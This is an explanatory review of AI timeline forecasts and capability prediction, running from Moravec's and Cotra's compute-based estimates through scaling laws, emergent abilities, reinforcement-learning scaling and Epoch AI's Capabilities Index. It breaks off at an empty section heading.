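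Moravec's speed forecasts were good. In 2010, seven of Nvidia's GTX 580 graphics cards, at about $500 each, together exceeded 10¹³ FLOP/s, at least ten years before the date he gave in 1988. The RTX 5090, which went on sale in January 2025 for $2,000, or close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars, does about 1.05 × 10¹⁴ 32-bit FLOP/s. That price excludes the rest of the computer, and the card reaches this speed only on work that splits into many parallel parts, but the forecast was right to within a few years.

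Kurzweil's forecasts of how much computing $1,000 would buy were too optimistic. Nvidia's RTX 3080 cost $700 in 2020 and did 30 trillion 32-bit FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought about 43 trillion FLOP/s. This was 230 times less than he forecast in 2005 and 470 times less than he forecast in 1999. Counting matrix units and lower-precision arithmetic narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, a 230-fold shortfall takes about 20 years to make up.

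The accuracy of the memory forecasts depends on what counts as memory. The RTX 5090 holds 32 gigabytes, about 1/3,000 of Moravec's figure. Disks could store 100 terabytes for about $1,400 at the end of 2022, which is less than $1,000 in 1998 money. But reading five 20-terabyte drives takes about 19 hours, even when they all run at once, and Moravec assumed one second. Speed and storage each reached his target at roughly the right price, but not in the same machine.

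### What the matching hardware could do

The capability claims did worse. Moravec's 1988 target of 10¹³ operations per second came within reach of supercomputers by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. Human-level AI still did not exist by 2010. Today's RTX 5090 also falls well short of a human mind, although it is fast enough for one by Moravec's estimate. The most capable language models run on groups of data-centre chips, and training them takes far larger machines.

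Moravec partly foresaw this when he predicted that factories would train robots on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own, then copy the results into each robot. For a robot with a computer as powerful as a human brain, the factory machine would do 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 3 × 10²⁴ in a year. Training Grok 4 took roughly 160 times that much compute but did not produce a humanlike robot.

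### Why estimates of the brain differ so much

Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) compares four ways of making the estimate: scaling up from a part of the brain such as the retina, adding up the work of the synapses, working back from the brain's energy use, and looking at how much information its parts exchange. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, the foundation where he worked, he concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software.

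In the synapse method, the uncertainty comes from both the number of signals and the arithmetic needed to imitate each one. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each passes on a signal about 0.1 to 2 times a second, so together they handle between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹⁵ signals per second. Imitating one signal may take only one FLOP if just the strength of the connection matters, but it could take 100 or more if the synapse's recent history and the shape of the receiving cell matter too. This gives a range of roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, and modelling the chemistry in more detail would raise it. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s was necessary, a figure close to the most that physics allows for the brain's energy use.

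Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures both fall within that range. The range spans four orders of magnitude, which hardware takes 33 years to cross at a doubling time of 2.5 years. Even a forecaster who knew the future price of computing exactly would therefore be unsure of the date by about three decades.

### Cotra: from running a model to training it

A computer that can run a brain-sized program is of little use until somebody finds the program. With neural networks, finding it means training, which takes far more computing than running the trained network for a second or a day. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) therefore estimated training compute. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, then also at Open Philanthropy, pictured it raising world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

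She assumed a model that uses 10¹⁶ FLOP to do what a person does in one second. This is ten times her central estimate for the brain, to allow for human designs being less efficient than evolved ones. In existing networks, that much computing goes with roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Training compute is then

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

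She estimated that the number of examples grows as the number of weights to the power 0.8. The middle term, which she called the effective horizon length, is how much experience the model needs before a trainer can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next word takes a second or less of experience per example, while learning a profession might take months or years. At 8.8 hours per example, the median of her middle case, her result of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP implies about 10¹⁴ examples.

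Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. In one simple model, a fraction *q* of the training examples goes to the shortest tasks, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next shortest, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes when *q* is 0.8 and 4.4 years when *q* is 0.2. Training compute differs by a factor of about 150,000 between the two, which is more than the range the synapse method gives for the brain.

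She did not choose a single answer. Instead she gave a probability to each of six biological comparisons, or anchors.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training compute, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, up to 17 minutes per example | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes (750 million), years per example | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
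| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, up to 32 years per example | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that even the evolution anchor is too low. For that anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution by 10²¹ animals alive at a time and 10⁴ FLOP/s per animal, about what a tiny worm's nervous system might do. For the lifetime anchor, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s over a billion seconds gives 10²⁴ FLOP. She multiplied this by 1,000 because neural networks learn from far more data than people do; GPT-3, for example, was trained on about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text.

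She also lowered the probability that transformative AI would need relatively little compute. She reasoned that if 10²³ FLOP were enough, some company would already have built it, so she set that probability to zero and scaled down the probabilities between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP. This removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor and 10% from the short-horizon anchor before she set the weights, and raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

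### Turning the anchors into dates

To put years on these figures, Cotra projected three trends:

- FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years.
- Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025, then doubles every 2.5 years until it equals 1% of the GDP of the richest economy.
- Better methods halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a fixed maximum gain.

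For each year, she estimated how much compute a project could afford and what share of each anchor's probability distribution lay below that amount. If 60% of the medium-horizon distribution lies below it in some year, that anchor adds 60% of its 30% weight, or 18 percentage points. The sum over all anchors is the chance that transformative AI is affordable by then. According to Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that chance was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

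Her projection of physical compute has been accurate so far. The costs in her report imply about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020. After two doublings of that figure, $1 billion would buy 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the 5 × 10²⁶ used to train Grok 4.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's assumptions with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record in earlier contests, expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost about $35 million. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost about $400 million. Cotra's figure was 2.5 times that amount, and the superforecasters' was about one-eleventh of it.

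### How much the efficiency rate moves the date

Cotra's efficiency forecast was much worse. She wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was OpenAI's image-recognition study, which gave a halving time of 16 months. She lengthened it because researchers could measure and improve image recognition directly but could not do the same for a transformative model. Later measurements for language models showed efficiency improving threefold a year or more, a halving time of under eight months.

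Cotra assumed that the compute required under the genome anchor would halve every three years and fall by at most a factor of about 1,000. In 2025 the requirement would be 9.5 × 10³² FLOP, two million times what a project could afford. From then on, affordable compute grows 1.74-fold a year and the requirement shrinks 1.26-fold, so the gap narrows 2.19-fold a year and closes in 18 years.

| Assumptions | Year the median requirement becomes affordable |
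|---|---|
| Halving every 3 years, at most 1,000-fold (Cotra) | 2043 |
| Halving every 7.6 months, at most 1,000-fold | 2041 |
| Halving every 7.6 months, no maximum | 2031 |
| As above, and physical compute grows 5-fold a year from July 2025 | 2029 |

A faster rate alone makes the date only about two years earlier, because improvements in methods would reach the 1,000-fold maximum by 2026. Removing the maximum makes the date another decade earlier. The maximum was as much a guess as the rate, but critics have given it much less attention. The last two rows assume that efficiency keeps tripling until the date shown, although part of the past gain may have come from larger training runs.

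### The revision and the retrospective

In 2022 Cotra moved her own median date from about 2050 to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough and that training on short tasks might suffice.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander returned to Cotra's forecast and found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold growth her approach had implied. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230. Nearly all of the error came from efficiency, which had grown 200% a year instead of the forecast 30%.

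Two earlier critics had identified the problem. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out that Cotra's elaborate model depended on a few weakly supported numbers, including an efficiency forecast based on one paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argued that Cotra had entered key rates as single values instead of ranges, which made the result look more certain than it was.

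Astral Codex Ten calls a date in the 2050s no longer plausible, but that judgement rests on newer forecasts. Transformative AI had not arrived by October 2026, so it is too early to check the 2052 median. The growth of the forecast's inputs can already be checked, and it gives some reason to doubt the lifetime anchor. If methods became three times as efficient each year after 2020, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's median, yet the world economy is not growing anywhere near 30% a year.

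The retrospective also dismisses the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours but have not transformed the economy. This confuses two kinds of horizon. Cotra's is the amount of experience per training example, while the AI evaluation organisation METR, whose results Alexander cites, measures the length of the tasks a finished model can do. If a model trained mostly to predict the next token can do programming tasks that take people hours, that is evidence for the short-horizon anchor, though not conclusive evidence, since developers now also train models on longer tasks.

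### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which he wrote as an imaginary conversation with Moravec and others. He argues that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind takes at each level of knowledge. In his view, Moravec could read only the first of these off a graph, and not knowing either of the other two was enough to invalidate his forecast.

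Yudkowsky was confident that a skilled designer could build a human-level mind that needs fewer operations than the brain uses. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to work in parallel. Although a fast chip can run parallel steps one after another, a slow parallel machine can't speed up a task whose steps have to happen in order. He added that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics requires for its computation. The energy argument is weaker, because using excess energy on each operation doesn't mean the brain performs more operations than it needs.

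Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, had already argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that Cotra's method sets limits on the date of transformative AI. He developed the point in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, arguing that if brute-force training of a very large network would work, then by the time somebody can afford it, somebody will have built transformative AI either that way or by a cheaper method. The estimate is then a soft upper limit on the date, whichever method succeeds and whether or not anyone understands intelligence.

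This depends on brute force working at all, which Yudkowsky doubted. He expected a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. The record supports Karnofsky on this point. Developers have gone well beyond GPT-4 with neural networks trained by the same basic procedure, and according to Astral Codex Ten the paradigm had not changed by early 2026. But the newer models also rely on training methods that Yudkowsky excluded from his prediction, so they are not a clean test of it.

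The record supports Yudkowsky's view of where such forecasts go wrong. Cotra's biggest known error was in forecasting the progress of methods, which Yudkowsky had called much harder to quantify than computing power. Present models also suggest that the brain's speed is a poor guide to how much computation a particular skill needs. At four tokens a second, about the speed at which people read, a language model with 70 billion weights does 5.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, almost 2,000 times less than Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ for the brain. Such a model does only part of what a brain does, but it writes fluently with that much computation. The comparison with the brain therefore overstates the computation needed to run the model, but it understates the text needed to train it, which is far more than any person reads.

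Yudkowsky was also suspicious of Cotra's median because it was 30 years away, as AI forecasts always are according to an old joke. Karnofsky replied that his own median was 40 years and that other readers of the same report had arrived at 15 or less. He also defended Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010–2020, arguing that if human-level AI arrives between 2025 and 2060, the forecast was impressively close for a technology nobody knew how to build. That defence assumes human-level AI will arrive in that period, though it will become stronger or weaker as the years pass.

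Reading Cotra's result as an upper limit also makes it harder to prove wrong, since an arrival in 2030 would not contradict "probably by 2052". But in a passage that Karnofsky quotes, Cotra called the result "a rough central estimate", and by that standard an arrival in 2030 would be a large miss. She expected the method to overstate the chances in the near term, when data and testing might hold developers back, and to understate them in the long term, when somebody might have found a different approach.

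### Davidson: a gap in effective compute

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The central quantity in his model is the gap between the effective compute needed to train AI that could do 20% of economically valuable tasks and the effective compute needed to train AI that could do all of them. His central estimate of this gap was four orders of magnitude. Effective compute would cross it in about seven years if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in about four years if it grew 10.7-fold a year.

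Davidson also included the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Systems that can do part of the work attract investment and help design better chips and methods, so the next systems arrive sooner. With this feedback, he expected AI to go from doing 20% of the work to 100% in about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten. The feedback also moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043.

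A forecaster can turn a gap into a date only by knowing where AI stands now. Davidson's original model took its end point largely from Cotra's anchors, at about 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 methods. Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox updated the model in 2025 with Epoch AI's growth rates and arrived at about 2030. The faster growth rates alone moved full automation only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from replacing the brain-based end point with one estimated by working up from current systems, on the guess that 2024 systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That lowered the requirement to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

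## From compute to benchmark scores: what scaling laws can predict

Cotra and Moravec had to guess how much compute a capable system would need, because nobody could test one. Developers of language models can do better by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to the results and extending it to the model they plan to build. They first predict the new model's loss from its training compute, which usually works well, and then predict its test scores from that loss, which often does not.

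### From compute to loss

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss from models trained by the same methods with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. It fitted a shorter version of the scaling law for size and data:

*L* = *a* · *C*^*b* + *c*

Here *C* is training compute, *b* is negative and *c* is the loss that no amount of compute removes. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss was close to the curve. But OpenAI published a chart without an error figure and kept the model's size, data and compute secret, so outsiders can't check how accurate the forecast was.

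*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) measures prediction error for smaller models, using 245 training runs from the Chinchilla study. It fits curves to models with up to 4 billion weights and uses them to predict the loss of the larger ones. The power law's predictions were off by 1.34% on average, and those of a more flexible curve by 0.79%. The power law's error rose to 1.92% when the fit included the weakest small models.

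Errors of around 1% matter more than they seem to, because loss changes slowly as compute grows. According to the Chinchilla formula, for a model with a loss of 2.00, an error of 0.79–1.34% is as large as the change in loss from multiplying its training compute by 1.4 to 1.8.

### How steady progress can look sudden

Suppose a task has ten steps and a mistake in any of them ruins the result. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% per step it succeeds 90% of the time.

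The table adds compute to this example, assuming that loss per step halves with each tenfold increase in compute and that accuracy per step is e^−loss.

| Relative compute | Loss per step | Accuracy per step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

The smallest model succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts. It would almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test, so a forecaster could not tell it apart from a model that will never learn the task. The logarithm of the success rate is much easier to extrapolate. From top to bottom it is −8, −4, −2, −1 and −0.5, halving as regularly as the loss does.

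OpenAI used a similar relationship to predict GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. It extrapolated the average logarithm of the success rate from models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. This only works if the small models solve each problem at least occasionally, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, for which a forecast would have been most useful. It divided the rest into six groups by difficulty and registered its predictions before training ended. The predictions were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

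GPT-4 also reversed a trend on a test called Hindsight Neglect, which asks whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50 is a bad one even if the player wins, because it loses $85 on average. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model first sees examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses, so it may wrongly learn to judge bets by their outcome. Larger models had made this mistake more often than smaller ones, until GPT-4 did much better. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted a lower score.

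### The dispute over abrupt abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then rose sharply. GPT-3 models began to add and subtract three-digit numbers at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. Wei and colleagues concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities.

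A score at chance can be misleading, as results on the Word in Context test show. The test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later beat chance without the changes they had suggested.

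In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the scoring method creates most of these jumps. They looked at claimed cases from BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% used one of two scores. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, as in the ten-step task. The other gives full credit if the model rates the correct option as most probable, and none otherwise.

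They then tested four GPT-3 models on arithmetic. Scores jumped at the largest size when they required every digit to be right, but improved smoothly with size when they counted wrong digits. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument. On six of their tasks, loss improved while scores stayed near chance. But they pointed out that abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where a model does not have to get a long answer exactly right. A forecaster also cannot tell when the score will start to rise just from knowing that the loss improves.

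Later experiments found that some jumps in performance remain even with smoother metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and a similar exam called C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability each model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of the model's probabilities. All three started to improve only after training loss fell below a threshold.

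Chance can also produce a jump in scores. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) repeatedly trained models to add numbers, using different random seeds. On longer sums, the results fell into two clusters even with a continuous score. If a developer trains only one model of each size, part of an apparent jump may therefore be due to chance.

The scoring explanation accounts well for the arithmetic cases and gives forecasters a better quantity to extrapolate. The jumps still matter to users, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Wei and colleagues described the change that users notice, and forecasting it still depends on small models having a measurable success rate.

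### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tested five model families on twelve benchmarks. It traced how each question's score was calculated to find the step at which multiple-choice scores become unpredictable.

On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability that a model gives to the correct answer, among everything it could write, had a correlation with training compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. Comparing the correct answer only with the other listed options reduced that share to 40%. Converting the result to right or wrong lowered the correlations further.

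Forecasting a multiple-choice benchmark score requires predicting the probabilities a model will give to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most probable wrong answer 1%, so it chooses correctly. If a larger model gives them 10% and 12%, it chooses the wrong answer, even though the correct one has become five times as probable.

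The Brier score did not solve this problem, because it also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 argument, from a paper with the same first author, because a continuous score can remove a sudden jump and still be hard to predict for individual questions.

### How often task-level laws hold

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported predictable scaling. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly in line with the fitted formula. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, rose suddenly, were noisy or showed no trend.

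The choice of text for measuring loss also changed the results. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both groups followed the same curve when they measured loss on C4. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared to score higher at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching from C4 to code reversed which group looked better.

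Small differences in the test also affect whether scores follow a trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction as models improved in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used more answer choices. The second study found no trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, but its models covered too narrow a range of loss to reveal one. The 39% figure therefore describes one set of models and tasks, and another study could find a different share.

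Loss is a better guide to capability when the training data stays the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that models trained on the same data have similar capabilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. This fits the finding that better data can raise benchmark scores more than it lowers loss on ordinary text.

*Predict before you train* (2026) shows how well both steps can work under these conditions. It fits a scaling law to 136 models trained on particle physics data, with five larger models held out. Models with lower loss were consistently better at rejecting unwanted background events after further training on that task. A physicist could therefore estimate the compute needed for a target score. But the result covers one model family and two known benchmarks, and the paper warns against applying it to arbitrary new questions.

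*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network and reports an average error of 1.99% in predicted accuracy across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for logistic curves. The network uses the accuracies a model has already reached during training, so it is more useful for predicting how a run will continue than for making predictions before the run starts.

An average score over many tasks is usually easier to predict than the score on a single task because some errors cancel. If the forecasts for 25 tasks had independent errors with a typical size of 10 points, the typical error of their average would be 2 points. In practice the improvement is smaller because the errors are partly shared. For example, better training data can raise many scores at once.

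### Predicting one benchmark from others

Tasks overlap in what they measure, so scores on some help to predict scores on the rest. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (Ye, Fu et al., 2023) searched BIG-bench for a small set of tasks from which to estimate results on all the others. It found a set a third the size of BIG-bench Hard, a standard selection, that was just as informative about new model families.

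*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) extended this idea to 77 public models from 21 families. It combined the models' benchmark scores into a few general abilities. One of these explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and three together explained about 97%. Within each family, the main ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, the relationship that Ho, Denain and colleagues later assumed for their combined benchmark score. The slope and level of the line differ between families. A model's score on a new task is an S-shaped function of these abilities.

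Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. They could predict scores on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, even when the weaker models did little better than chance. Predictions made directly from compute were much worse. Ruan's team also published its predictions in May 2024, and they held up when checked against 20 models released by September, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

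This is good evidence that many jumps are steep but regular curves. But the method needs a model's scores on other benchmarks, so somebody must already have trained and tested the model. Forecasting from compute alone also requires the slope and level of the line for the new model family.

Later work estimates the best score that developers can reach with a given amount of compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted an S-shaped curve to results from thousands of post-trained models, so that 98% of models should score below it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve reaches 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54% on difficult mathematics problems.

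The curve was fitted to models from one period and checked against models from the next, usually three months later. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On the mathematics problems, newer models kept scoring above the old curve.

The 2-point figure describes how many models fell below the line, not how far below it they fell, so it does not show that a model's score can be predicted to within 2 points. The average error in this share was 2.2 points with the S-shaped curve and 3.6 points with a flat line that ignored compute, so including compute reduced the error only moderately. Zhang and colleagues also tested the curve only within the range of compute used to fit it. The results therefore support forecasts of what other developers will soon achieve at a familiar scale, but are much weaker evidence about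 larger training runs.

### Scaling reinforcement learning

Many recent gains come from reinforcement learning, in which a developer has a model attempt problems and adjusts its weights to make successful answers more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how the success rate grows with this kind of training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

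success rate = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the success rate at the start and *A* is the ceiling. *C*_mid is the compute needed to reach half the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training for a model with 8 billion weights stayed close to the results when training continued to 100,000. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed close to the results up to 45,000. The test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, which makes prediction easier than it would be for an unfamiliar task.

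The ceiling depends on the training recipe. Using more precise numbers in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some recipes that looked better early on had lower ceilings, so Khatri and colleagues recommend comparing the fitted curves instead of the early scores.

A simpler formula adds a fixed gain for each doubling of compute. The table shows why a short run of points can't distinguish it from the S-shaped curve. The formula's straight line passes through the first three points of the curve, with *B* set to 1.

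| Compute relative to *C*_mid | Share of possible gain, S-shaped curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 83% |
| 8 | 89% | 100% |
| 16 | 94% | 117% |

The forecasts differ by only 3 points one doubling beyond the fitted range. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found the same problem in real training runs. Both formulas fitted almost perfectly, and their forecasts for mathematics and average scores were reliable up to twice the compute. Forecasts for coding and planning varied more. The plateau usually appears only at far more compute than most researchers can afford.

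A successful forecast at twice the compute is therefore weak evidence about the ceiling. Developers also increase compute much more than twofold between models. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in o3 as in its predecessor, o1.

### Compute spent on each answer

A trained model can also score higher if it uses more compute for each answer. Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of mathematics competition problems, and on the harder FrontierMath problems. It varied the limit on how many tokens the model could write while reasoning.

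| Limit on reasoning tokens | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| No extended reasoning | 22% | 3% |
| 16,000 | 47% | 4% |
| 32,000 | 53% | 3% |
| 64,000 | 58% | 3% |

The training compute was the same in every row, so it cannot predict the score on its own. Doubling the limit from 16,000 tokens added 6 points on the easier test, and doubling it again added 5, while FrontierMath scores barely changed. Extra reasoning therefore helps most with problems the model can almost solve, though one model at four settings is too little evidence to establish a law. The limits are also maximums, so the model may have used fewer tokens.

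A developer can also let a model make several attempts. On the ten-step task, a model with 80% accuracy per step succeeds 11% of the time. If it makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.89¹⁰, or about 68%. This helps only if the user can recognise a correct answer, for example by running a program. Attempts by the same model often repeat the same mistake, which reduces the gain.

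If nobody can check the answers, a developer can have a model attempt a problem several times and choose the most common answer. Ruan and colleagues tested this with five attempts at each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They could predict how stronger models would score from the results of weaker ones. As models became more capable, the benefit of choosing the most common answer grew less than the benefit of writing out the steps before answering.

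### How Epoch AI estimates the Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks are poor yardsticks over long periods because the best models soon score close to 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The method resembles the scoring of school exams with questions of different difficulty. It estimates an ability *C* for each model, and a difficulty *D* and a slope *α* for each benchmark, so that the following formula fits all the observed scores as closely as possible:

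expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a steep slope, scores rise from low to high over a narrow range of ability. The table shows expected scores on two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.2.

| Model's ECI | Benchmark of difficulty 140 | Benchmark of difficulty 160 |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 0.2% |
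| 140 | 50% | 2% |
| 150 | 88% | 12% |
| 160 | 98% | 50% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 88% |

Scores on the easier benchmark barely differ among models above 160, and scores on the harder one barely differ among models below 140. Models near 150 get informative scores on both, which lets Epoch AI place the two benchmarks on one scale. It can then compare an early model with a recent one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. When Epoch AI published the formula, it had 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks.

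ECI points have no absolute meaning because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 1,000 to every *C* and *D* would not change any prediction, nor would doubling them all and halving every slope. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. A score of 150 therefore does not mean 15% more ability than 130, and a score of zero does not mean a model has no ability.

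Differences between scores are more meaningful. In theory, a gain of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but its practical value may vary. Epoch AI also re-estimates everything when new results arrive, so a model's score can change slightly without new tests of that model.

The index is much less precise about single benchmarks. In Epoch AI's data, Falcon-180B, Qwen-14B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B all have an ECI between 113 and 114, but they scored 54%, 61% and 84% on GSM8K. A single number for general ability can't show that a model is unusually good at mathematics for its overall level.

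Combining benchmarks also does not remove the effects of training for the tests. Epoch AI requires at least four results for each model in its index and runs some tests itself, which reduces the influence of results that developers choose to publish. It still warns that the index may overrate models whose developers optimise for benchmarks, and sees some evidence that this is more common among open-weight models.

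### What planned compute can predict

The accuracy of a forecast depends on what the forecaster knows besides the compute budget. A developer who keeps the same methods and data can predict loss well, and can predict some benchmark scores if smaller models occasionally succeed at the tasks. The table lists the forecast errors researchers have measured.

| Quantity | Range of the test | Error | Source |
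|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | From models of up to 4 billion weights to larger ones | 0.8–1.3% | *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* |
| Accuracy on 66 tasks | Continuing from earlier results in training | 2.0–3.6% on average | *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* |
| Success rate after more reinforcement learning | Up to twice the compute | Small in mathematics, larger in coding and planning | *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* |

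None of these tests measures the forecast error for an unfamiliar benchmark at 100 or 1,000 times the compute. The forecast of GPT-4's coding performance extrapolated that far, but only for one selected set of problems, and OpenAI did not publish the forecast's average error.

An outside forecaster usually knows less than the developer. If a company announces a training run two years in advance, the forecaster also has to guess how quickly the company's methods will improve, and estimates of that rate differ widely. The developer can reduce this uncertainty by training smaller models with the new methods, but outsiders rarely see those results before the release.

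## Compute growth against AI capability and practical results since 2020

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, but capability has not improved at a steady rate. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The best ECI score has risen 14 points a year since then, according to Epoch AI.

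### A faster index on the same compute

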